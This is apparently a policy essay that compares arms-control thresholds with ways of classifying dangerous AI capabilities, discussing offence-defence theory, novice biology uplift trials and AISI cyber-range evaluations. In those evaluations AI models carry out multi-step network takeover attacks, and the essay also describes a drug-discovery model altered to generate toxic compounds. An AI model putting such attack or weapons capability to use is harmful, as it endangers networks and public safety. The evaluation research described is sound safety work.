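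The 1922 definition of a carrier covered only ships above 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards Japan's limit of 81,000 tons. Japan designed the *Ryujo* at about 8,000 tons to exploit this loophole. The 1930 treaty closed it by counting carriers of every size. Its Article 4, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also barred carriers of 10,000 tons or less from mounting guns above 6.1 inches.

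The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) dealt better with vehicles just below a threshold. It allowed each alliance 20,000 battle tanks, which it defined as armoured fighting vehicles weighing at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a gun of at least 75 mm that can turn full circle. A 16-tonne vehicle with the same gun was not a battle tank, but it counted towards a separate, much lower limit on such vehicles above 6 tonnes. The Soviet Union tried to get round the limits by transferring three army divisions to the navy and claiming that the treaty did not cover their equipment. It gave way in June 1991 after Western governments objected.

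The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty defined the range of a new ballistic missile as the longest distance it had flown in tests, and that of a new cruise missile as the distance it could fly before it ran out of fuel. One long test flight could therefore move a ballistic missile out of the banned class. In 2012 Russia flew its RS-26 about 5,800 km, which made it an intercontinental missile, and later tested it at about 2,000 km.

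The cruise missile rule depended on how far a missile could fly, which is harder for outsiders to establish. The United States accused Russia of testing the 9M729 cruise missile beyond 500 km, while Russia said its maximum range was 480 km. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, and the two governments had not resolved the dispute when the treaty ended in August 2019.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among exporting countries that also dates from 1987, uses two numbers together. Its members presume against selling any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The 500 kg figure was meant to match the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so one that carries 800 kg for 260 km is below the range limit as sold but might reach 320 km with a 500 kg warhead. Exporters must therefore consider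 what a missile could do at other combinations of range and payload.

Chemical and biological warheads can weigh much less than 500 kg, so in 1993 the members added a purpose test, a presumption against selling missiles of any size that they believe the buyer intends for weapons of mass destruction. Large surveillance drones later caused the opposite problem, because they crossed both limits without being much like ballistic missiles. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat many drones slower than 800 km/h less strictly, which in effect added a third number.

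### A test of behaviour

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against strategic missiles, the long-range missiles each country could use to strike the other. It did not restrict defences against aircraft. Because an air-defence missile might also be able to hit a strategic missile, Article VI prohibited both countries from giving non-ABM systems that ability or testing them "in an ABM mode".

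A government can hide what its engineers know more easily than it can hide a missile test, which other countries can watch with radar and satellites. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar to track strategic missiles in flight. The United States complained, and the activity stopped. But a rule based on testing had two weaknesses. A system might have the forbidden ability without having been tested, and the treaty set no speed above which a target counted as resembling a strategic missile.

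The lack of a defined speed mattered in the 1990s, when the United States developed defences against shorter-range missiles. In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreements that set numerical limits. These allowed interceptors that flew no faster than 3 km per second, provided their owner never tested them against a target faster than 5 km per second or with a range above 3,500 km. The two target limits were nearly equivalent, since a ballistic missile needs a speed of roughly 5 km per second to travel 3,500 km.

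For faster interceptors, the negotiators agreed on the same limits for test targets but could not agree that meeting them was enough to comply with the treaty. Each country would still have to judge for itself whether a fast interceptor complied. The figures therefore resolved the original dispute only in the easier cases. The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002.

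### Export limits on computers

Western governments restricted computer exports during the Cold War because scientists could use powerful machines to design nuclear weapons and break codes. In the 1990s the United States set its limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This measures a computer's speed, while the thresholds in AI law measure the total computation used to train a model. Exporters usually needed a licence to sell a machine above the limit to countries such as Russia, China and India, and at first the limit was lower for military buyers.

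| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold in just over six years. Ordinary computers were improving so fast that each new limit soon covered office servers, and in 1999 even a desktop. Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 that year as a supercomputer and joked about the export rules. Buyers could also link many small machines, each below the limit, into one powerful system.

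In 2006 the United States changed the unit as well. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, adds up the processors in a machine:

APP = Σ (Wᵢ × Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a processor's peak speed in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second. The weight Wᵢ is 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised type common in scientific supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. The first limit was 0.75, so a machine built from ordinary processors reached it at a peak speed of 2.5 trillion operations per second. The weights helped to separate scientific machines from office ones, but the limit still had to rise later.

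Officials raised the limit to a level they could still enforce, because anyone could buy the weaker machines. Those machines were still as useful to a weapons designer as before, since a calculation that needed 2,000 MTOPS in 1995 still needed 2,000 in 2002. By then the limit was based on how scarce computers were rather than how dangerous they were.

### Clarity, evasion, ageing and verification

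Lamberth and Scharre found that simple, complete bans have worked better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The detailed American and Soviet treaties were exceptions, which Lamberth and Scharre explain by noting that the treaties had few parties and limited what each side built in peacetime. Numerical limits also need careful definitions. The naval powers had to agree that a ship's tonnage excluded its fuel, and the missile treaty needed separate rules for ballistic and cruise missiles.

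States evade numerical limits and purpose-based rules in different ways. Japan, with the *Mogami* guns, and Russia, with the long RS-26 flight, exploited numerical limits in public, and a rival could copy them or ask for a better rule. The Soviet Union had to keep its biological weapons programme secret because no redesign would have made it legal. A purpose-based rule therefore has fewer legal loopholes, but depends more on inspectors or defectors to expose cheating.

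How quickly a number becomes outdated depends on what it measures. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), guidance for companies, still lists the original Schedule 2 reporting quantities, because a kilogram of a given chemical is as poisonous now as it was in 1993. The computer limits, by contrast, lasted months or a few years. An outdated number also does less harm when it only triggers inspections. After the Navalny poisoning, states had to add chemicals to the list but could keep the definition of a chemical weapon.

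Numerical limits are not always easier to verify than categorical ones. Governments could count missile silos by satellite, but in the 1920s nobody outside a shipyard could weigh a cruiser. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention check both kinds of limit by comparing a site's stocks and records with the quantities and purposes it has declared. They can do this because member governments agreed to let them in, whereas members of the Biological Weapons Convention never agreed to inspections.

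A treaty's success may also have little to do with its design. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) treats a weapon's military value as the most important influence on whether states will give it up. Blinding lasers and poison gas had little value to most armies by the time governments banned them. A purpose rule as well written as those bans probably would not have persuaded the naval powers to give up the battleship.

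## Offensive character as a test for AI capabilities

The delegates of 1932 could not agree whether tanks and submarines were offensive, but their first test, offensive character, still has appeal for AI because it requires no numerical threshold. If drafters could identify the capabilities that help attackers more than defenders, governments could restrict only those. To apply the test, drafters would have to establish whether a capability favours attack by its nature or only when somebody chooses to attack with it.

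### Tool, user and balance

A tool's character is what it can and cannot do, whoever uses it. A harbour wall, for example, cannot be used to invade another country. A user's intent is what a particular person means to do with the tool, so a burglar and a surgeon can wear the same gloves for different purposes. The balance between attack and defence compares the effort each side needs. A cheap padlock favours the owner if it takes an hour to force, but favours the thief if a bent wire opens it in two seconds.

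A maker's intentions do not reliably predict how its technology will be used. According to Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, the drone maker DJI firmly opposes military use of its products, yet fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. The term "dual-use" does not show whether a technology is offensive either. In export control it usually means that a technology has both civilian and military uses, but an army can use military technology to defend itself and a criminal can use civilian technology to attack.

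Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, call AI systems "generally agnostic" between offence and defence, with some exceptions. They think whether a system favours attackers or defenders depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and that the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They also think attackers often have the advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. These claims are compatible, since a tool that both sides can use may still help one side more. For example, fraudsters and banks can both use software that imitates voices, but fraudsters may gain more from it.

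### The dispute over offence and defence

In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis separated two questions: whether countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and whether attack or defence has the advantage. He was writing about the security dilemma, in which a country that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe. If countries could buy weapons that only defend, the dilemma would almost disappear, and they could agree to ban offensive ones.

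Jervis admitted that no simple definition separates offensive from defensive weapons. Between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga had said that the difference depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that there were clear cases on both sides even if nobody could draw a fine line between them. Jervis, who largely agreed with Simon, thought that a purely defensive weapon, such as a fixed fortification, keeps an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Weapons that break fortifications or depend on surprise are mostly offensive.

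His discussion of tanks suggests a more practical rule. France could have used its tanks to stop the German invasion of 1940, so tanks can defend. But France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, whereas Germany would have needed them to break through the French lines even if France had had none. A drafter can therefore ask whether someone who only wanted to defend would still want a capability if no attacker had it.

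Whether a weapon is offensive can depend on the circumstances. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to protect its troops, though such missiles look defensive. Between nuclear powers, the usual labels of offensive and defensive can reverse. A missile aimed at a city deters attack, while a system that shoots down missiles might let its owner strike first without fear of retaliation.

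Another American political scientist, Jack Levy, criticised the concept of an offence-defence balance in 1984. Scholars had defined the balance in several ways, including the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the relative cost of attack and defence, and the incentive to strike first. A claim that is plausible under one definition can be false or circular under another. For example, "countries strike first when the offence has the advantage" is nearly circular if "advantage" means that a country benefits from striking first. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theory.

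Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, reply that the balance can have a clear definition, and that critics have exaggerated how hard it is to measure. They define it as a ratio:

B = (cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory) / (cost of the forces the defender has deployed).

Suppose a country has spent $10 billion on its defences and an invader would need $30 billion of forces to break through, so the ratio of the invader's spending to the defender's is 3. If new drones let the invader succeed with $15 billion, the ratio falls to 1.5 and attack has become easier. The ratio covers everything that both sides use, so nobody has to decide whether a drone is an offensive weapon. This answers much of Levy's criticism, but it measures the balance between attack and defence and no longer tries to sort weapons by character.

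In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones uses "offense-defense theory" to mean a collection of hypotheses and concedes that it is not, strictly speaking, a theory. This also weakens Levy's objection, since each hypothesis can use its own definition. However, evidence for one hypothesis then does little to support the others.

Later critics objected to how many factors the theorists had included in the balance. A book review from Air University Press reports that Richard Betts and others attacked it as a "gross megavariable" that mixes many components yet ignores how strong each country is and what it has at stake. Keir Lieber added that judgements about whether a weapon's use is offensive remain subjective. Some defenders of the theory deliberately include geography and alliances because they affect whether an invasion succeeds. Including them may help to explain wars,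 but it is less useful to a drafter, who can regulate a technology but not geography.

Equipment is also doubtful evidence of intent. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, contrasts two schools of international relations theory. Defensive realists think a country's military posture may reveal its intentions, while offensive realists expect aggressors to hide theirs. A government that builds AI hacking tools would have a similar reason to describe them as defensive.

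### Finding software vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner does not allow. A defender who finds one can write a correction, called a patch, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Software makers would want the ability to find flaws even if no attacker had an AI system, because people already find them by hand. The ability is therefore not offensive under the rule drawn from Jervis's tanks.

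Who gains depends on who finishes first. Suppose the attacker finds a flaw on day a and needs e days to write an exploit. The defender finds it on day d and needs p days to write a patch and get it onto users' machines. The attacker then has

W = (d + p) − (a + e)

days in which to use the exploit. Suppose the exploit takes 2 days, the patch takes 5 days to write, and users take another 30 to install it. If both sides get the same AI system on day 0 and find the flaw at once, W is 35 − 2 = 33 days. If the software maker gets the system 40 days earlier than the attacker, W is 35 − 42 = −7, so the patch is in place a week before the exploit exists. The AI system has the same capability in both cases.

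Even a patch released quickly can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated. The makers of some industrial and medical equipment never issue patches, so a head start is of little use to its owners.

How good the AI system is also matters. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, on whose work Corsi and colleagues build, found in a simple model of cyberattacks that growing investment on both sides favours attack at first and defence later. An invented program with 100 flaws shows how this can happen. Suppose each side independently finds a share s of the flaws, and the defender immediately patches all the flaws it finds. The expected number left for the attacker to use is

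100 × s × (1 − s).

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share s of them. Attackers then find 9 flaws that defenders miss if s is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. Better flaw-finding therefore helps attackers until both sides find half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. Real programs are more complicated, because programmers keep adding flaws and the two sides rarely have equal resources. But even in this simple case, a drafter could not say which side an improvement would help without an estimate of s.

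### Designing pathogens

The ability to design a pathogen that spreads more easily or kills more often than natural ones is much closer to being offensive by nature. Someone who only wanted to protect the public would have little use for such a design if nobody else could produce one. The main exception is research that creates dangerous strains to prepare for them, and biologists disagree about whether its benefits justify the risk.

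Defence is also slower than attack, and faster design would do little to change that. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after eleven months of testing and manufacturing. AI might shorten some of those later stages, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether a vaccine protects volunteers. An attacker needs no safety trials and perhaps only one successful release, because the pathogen then spreads by itself.

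Defenders can reduce the attacker's advantage, and attackers may fail to exploit it. Masks and good ventilation work against many airborne pathogens, including unknown ones, and a country could have them ready before an attack. Attackers also have to grow, store and spread what they design. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money in the 1990s but failed with both anthrax and botulinum toxin. These obstacles make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't make the design useful to defenders.

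The result also depends on how narrowly the drafter describes the capability. Corsi and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Researchers can use it to look for new treatments, but it could also help somebody design a harmful biological agent. A rule against "advanced biological design" would cover both uses, while a rule against making pathogens more transmissible would not affect most medical research.

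### Automating AI research

A system that automates AI research writes code, runs experiments and trains other AI systems. People can use the better AI it produces to break into computers, protect them or translate novels. Companies want faster research for commercial reasons whether or not anyone plans an attack, so asking whether a pure defender would want the system does not show whether it is offensive. A machine tool factory presents the same difficulty, because its customers may build tractors or tanks.

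Automated research could still affect the balance. Jervis divided the balance into two parts: how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar spent on attack, and whether it is better to strike first. Faster research has no obvious effect on the cost of defence, since it could improve both sides' technology. But it could affect the incentive to strike first, because a government that expected a rival to gain a permanent lead would have a reason to act beforehand, by sabotage or force.

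Whether this happened would depend on how large the lead was, how long it lasted and what governments believed about it. Their beliefs could be wrong. Before the First World War, most European leaders thought attack had the advantage and felt pressure to move first, but trenches and machine guns then favoured the defence.

Boulanin and colleagues describe a slower way the same danger could arise, in which the countries best placed to use advanced AI speed up their science and then modernise their arsenals. The danger in this case comes from an unequal distribution of power. Officials in two rival countries could study the same research system and each call it defensive if their own country had it and offensive if the other did.

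### Defining weaponization by intent and capability

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes a definition of AI weaponization that does not depend on these labels. A system can meet it through either "intentional employment" or "objective immediate capability". The effects that count are physical, digital or psychological harm, a "decisive asymmetric advantage" in conflict, and material help towards any of these.

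The offensive-character test considers capability as well as intent because intent is hard to prove and a rule based on intent alone would not prevent enough harm. A system that can design new pathogens, or write exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker, therefore counts as offensive whatever its developer intended. The harmful use must be possible immediately or after a trivial modification, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets does not count.

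Gupta and Reddie cite an experiment in which researchers made a small modification to an AI system for drug discovery, so that it favoured toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of which were not on any official watchlist. The system would presumably meet the definition, although its makers built it to find medicines.

The definition also covers small, specialised systems, which rules based on training compute miss. According to Gupta and Reddie, Ukraine's military uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. But Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, so a definition that covers those models does not distinguish attack from defence, or criminals from security companies that write exploits to show customers flaws in their software.

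Gupta and Reddie base their approach on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. This law judges a weapon by its effects and foreseeable uses, which suits software better than a physical description would. But it binds invaders and defenders equally, so it cannot provide a test of offensive character. Their proposal works better as a test of how much harm a system can do.

The definition contains no numbers, and somebody must still decide what "immediate", "trivial", "materially" and "decisive" mean. Gupta and Reddie would use benchmarks, which are standard tests with specified data, performance measures, conditions and hardware. A cyber benchmark would measure how long a system takes to find a flaw and how often its exploits work. A chemical benchmark would test whether a system can design a new toxic molecule or a practical way to make one. Regulators would use the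 results to set and update the numerical thresholds needed to enforce the definition, such as those for chip exports.

### Restricting access instead of classifying

A regulator could also leave a capability unclassified and control who may use it. Corsi and colleagues list six factors that influence whether AI helps attackers or defenders, and treat access as separate from raw capability. They cite GPT-4, which OpenAI first offered to approved developers and then to a gradually wider public. By contrast, anyone could download the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the language model BLOOM.

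Giving defenders early access works well for AI that finds software flaws, because a software maker can use a head start of a few weeks to finish a patch. It helps much less with pathogens, because a health agency would have to predict which of many possible designs an attacker would choose and then spend months testing a vaccine for each. A regulator would therefore have to keep the ability to design pathogens from almost everybody for as long as defence remained slower than attack. Restricting access to automated AI research could increase the danger by giving a few companies or governments a lasting lead.

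Restrictions also keep useful tools from defenders. A small hospital without approved access, for instance, would have to rely on its software suppliers to find and fix flaws. The restrictions stop working if somebody steals the model or a competitor releases a similar one for anyone to download. Officials would still have to decide which capabilities to restrict and whom to trust. Deciding whom to trust can be difficult even with well-known organisations, since some intelligence agencies both protect their own country's computers and break into those of other countries.

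Access rules make the judgement about users explicit. An official can approve a software maker and refuse an anonymous buyer without claiming that the tool is defensive in one case and offensive in the other.

### Clear cases and judgements about users

Without a numerical threshold, the test of offensive character works best for capabilities that a pure defender would hardly want and that take much longer to protect against than to use in an attack. Few AI capabilities meet both conditions, but careful wording can isolate some that do. In cybersecurity, for example, building a program that spreads by itself and destroys data probably qualifies, unlike finding flaws, because defenders have little use for such a program and must clean up each infected network separately.

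To label flaw-finding in general as offensive or defensive, a drafter would need to estimate how long patching takes and how many flaws each side can find. Those estimates would differ between a web browser that updates overnight and a power station that updates once a year, so one label could not be right for both. For automated AI research, better measurements of the system would not determine whether it is offensive, because that label would be a judgement about the people who control it.

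## Effectiveness: how much help, to whom, compared with what

In 1932 the Land Commission could apply the second test, effectiveness against national defence, to large guns because it chose a specific target, a metre or two of concrete. AI advice has no standard target. An explanation of basic laboratory technique might be decisive for a student but no help to a professor. A drafter who calls an AI system "effective" at helping people make weapons therefore has to specify who is using it, what they would have used instead, and how much of the work they must complete.

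### User, baseline and task

Karnofsky sets separate tripwires for two users of AI advice on chemical and biological weapons, and a model could cross either without crossing the other. The first user is a person with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the first tripwire if it can advise that person as effectively as a human expert could. The second user is a moderately resourced state programme, whose staff already have some expertise. A model crosses the second tripwire if it can raise the staff to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts as of 2023.

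Companies also use different baselines. Anthropic's policy, as Karnofsky quoted it in 2024, compared its models with search engines and textbooks. Google's referred to "other means", which leaves open whether older AI models count. The choice of baseline matters if models improve in small steps. Suppose each new model multiplies novices' success by 1.4. No model doubles success over its predecessor, but by the third model success is 1.4³ ≈ 2.7 times what it was with the internet alone. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but is becoming harder to recreate. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so researchers who want an internet-only group have to block them.

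The task can be a single step or a chain of steps. Suppose making something takes ten steps and a novice has an 80% chance of completing each one. The chance of finishing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A model that makes one step certain raises this to only 13%, but a model that raises every step to 90% raises it to 35%. But if nine steps are easy and one is very hard, help with the hard step could be worth more than help with all the others.

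### Four kinds of evaluation

Question sets, which measure a model's knowledge, are the cheapest capability evaluations because a computer can mark thousands of answers quickly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models already outperform experts on questions about biological protocols and troubleshooting. But experts wrote those questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to laboratory work, but they don't involve handling equipment.

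In an agent task, the model uses software tools to get something done. A common cybersecurity example is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has used such challenges since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, so AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where a model must combine many skills to finish an attack.

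Agent tasks and cyber ranges don't normally include a human user, so they measure what a model can do alone. A controlled trial measures uplift directly, because researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, so the groups differ on average only in their access to it. But trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after companies had released newer models.

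### When failing a test counts as reassurance

Karnofsky's limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, also help testers design tests that are easier to run. A team identifies a skill that a model would need to pass the limit eval and tests that skill first. For example, a model that cannot explain why a batch of cells has died probably cannot guide a novice through weeks of growing cells. Failing the easier test is good evidence that the model would fail the limit eval.

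This reasoning works only if the skill is necessary and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. A novice who learned how to grow cells by watching online videos might need the model only for other steps. In that case, a model could fail the question about dead cells and still provide the help the novice needs.

For biological weapons, Karnofsky suggests a safe task in which determined novices work with a harmless pathogen that presents similar difficulties, concentrating on the hardest parts. They would have the model, basic equipment and public information, and a control group would try the task without the model.

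Other tripwires need different participants. For state programmes, Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. They produced a credible design within three years, though they did not have to obtain the material or build anything. For cyberattacks, he would ask experts like those in a moderately resourced state programme to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. For persuasion, specialists would design an AI campaign and compare its cost per changed vote with that of television advertisements or canvassing.

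### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trial by Hong and colleagues is close to the experiment Karnofsky described for novices. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

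Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. The core sequence had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

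| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core success assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core success forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The difference on the core sequence could easily have been due to chance. But with only nine successes in total, the trial had little power to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at such low rates is nearly the same as a doubling of the success rate.

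The researchers then combined the results of all five laboratory tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance. Two other results also suggested modest help. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group, and the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

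The participants did not always use the models well. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Training the participants better might have produced more uplift, but it would also have made them less typical of novices. Poor prompting is partly due to the user, so its effects should count in the result for a tier that concerns novices.

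The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. It was harder in others, since participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home. Its result therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a determined novice could do.

### Has the model doubled a novice's success?

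Suppose a company places a model in a stricter tier if it "doubles a novice's success". On the core sequence, the measured ratio is 5.2% / 6.6%, or about 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The estimate for a typical task is 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, and 2, which would put the model in the stricter tier. The company could not show from these results whether the model belongs in that tier.

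The same trial of the same model would give a clearer answer if the tier began at a different threshold. A threshold of triple the success on a typical task would lie outside the interval, whose upper end is 2.62. If any improvement were enough, the analysis would give about an 85% probability that the model had crossed the threshold.

The wording also has to specify the task. In the internet group, 55.3% of novices succeeded at growing cells. Doubling that would require a success rate above 110%, so no model could enter the tier on this task, even if it helped every novice succeed. On the core sequence, a model could double the success rate and almost seven in eight novices would still be unable to finish.

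A larger trial could settle whether the model doubles success on the core sequence. For a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. With the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning, n is about 72, close to the number they recruited. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed about 350 people in each group, or 700 altogether. A company is unlikely to run a trial of that size for every new model, so its policy should also state what happens when the evidence is unclear. Some companies put a model in the stricter tier as a precaution if they cannot rule it out.

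### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The trial may have turned out as it did because novices lack practical skill that no text can teach, or because the models gave them bad advice. Newer models would help much more in the second case.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found evidence of bad advice. They concentrated on DNA assembly, the one task in which the AI group had a lower success rate than the internet group. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before doing any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had also requested several others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

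The success rate for the practical work could therefore have been as high as 12 of 29 (41%), compared with 12 of 56 (21%) on the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic because people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work.

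Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. But their evidence concerns the models' advice and does not show how many novices would succeed with it. Mid-2025 results are therefore a poor basis for concluding that a model released in late 2026 falls below a tier.

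### Can, usually does or reliably does

AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", raises a different difficulty, because the model works alone and its results vary between runs. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps per run. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

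In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Whether any of these models has reached a tier depends on the verb in the tier's definition.

| The model … complete the attack | April version, 3 of 10 | May version, 6 of 10 |
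|---|---|---|
| can (at least once) | Yes | Yes |
| usually does (more than half the time) | Not shown | Probably, but not established |
| reliably does (at least nine times in ten) | No | No |

With three successes in ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and with six, from about 26% to 88%. The April version might therefore also have succeeded more than half the time over a longer series. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least nine times in ten, a tester would need about 29 successes in a row.

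Small improvements on each step greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed the attack 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time. Raising that to about 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but a tier based on single skills could still miss most of this improvement.

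Whether a tier definition should say "can" or "reliably does" also depends on how much a failure sets the attacker back. If attempts are easy to repeat and nobody notices them, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent tries, so for that attacker "can" is close to "reliably does". Reliability matters much more if the first failed attempt alerts the defenders, or if a laboratory failure wastes three months.

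AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm, and Mythos Preview began with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks where somebody had already gained access, but not that it could defeat well-defended ones. However, AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and expected better results with more, so the measured capability also depends on how much computing the tester pays for.

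Failures on a long chain also need careful interpretation. The April version could not complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck on ordinary office systems, so the result did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The May version completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The baseline is the time a human expert takes, and the tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours is

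P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only two hours. A tier that begins at "eight-hour tasks" must therefore also state how often the model has to succeed. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the model may finish them much faster.

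To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 took a human eight hours or more. By May, the best models were succeeding on so many of these that METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks can still show that a model's time horizon exceeds a low threshold, but not whether it exceeds a much higher one. AISI had the same problem with its short cyber tasks, because Mythos Preview completed all six of those lasting eight hours or more on every attempt.

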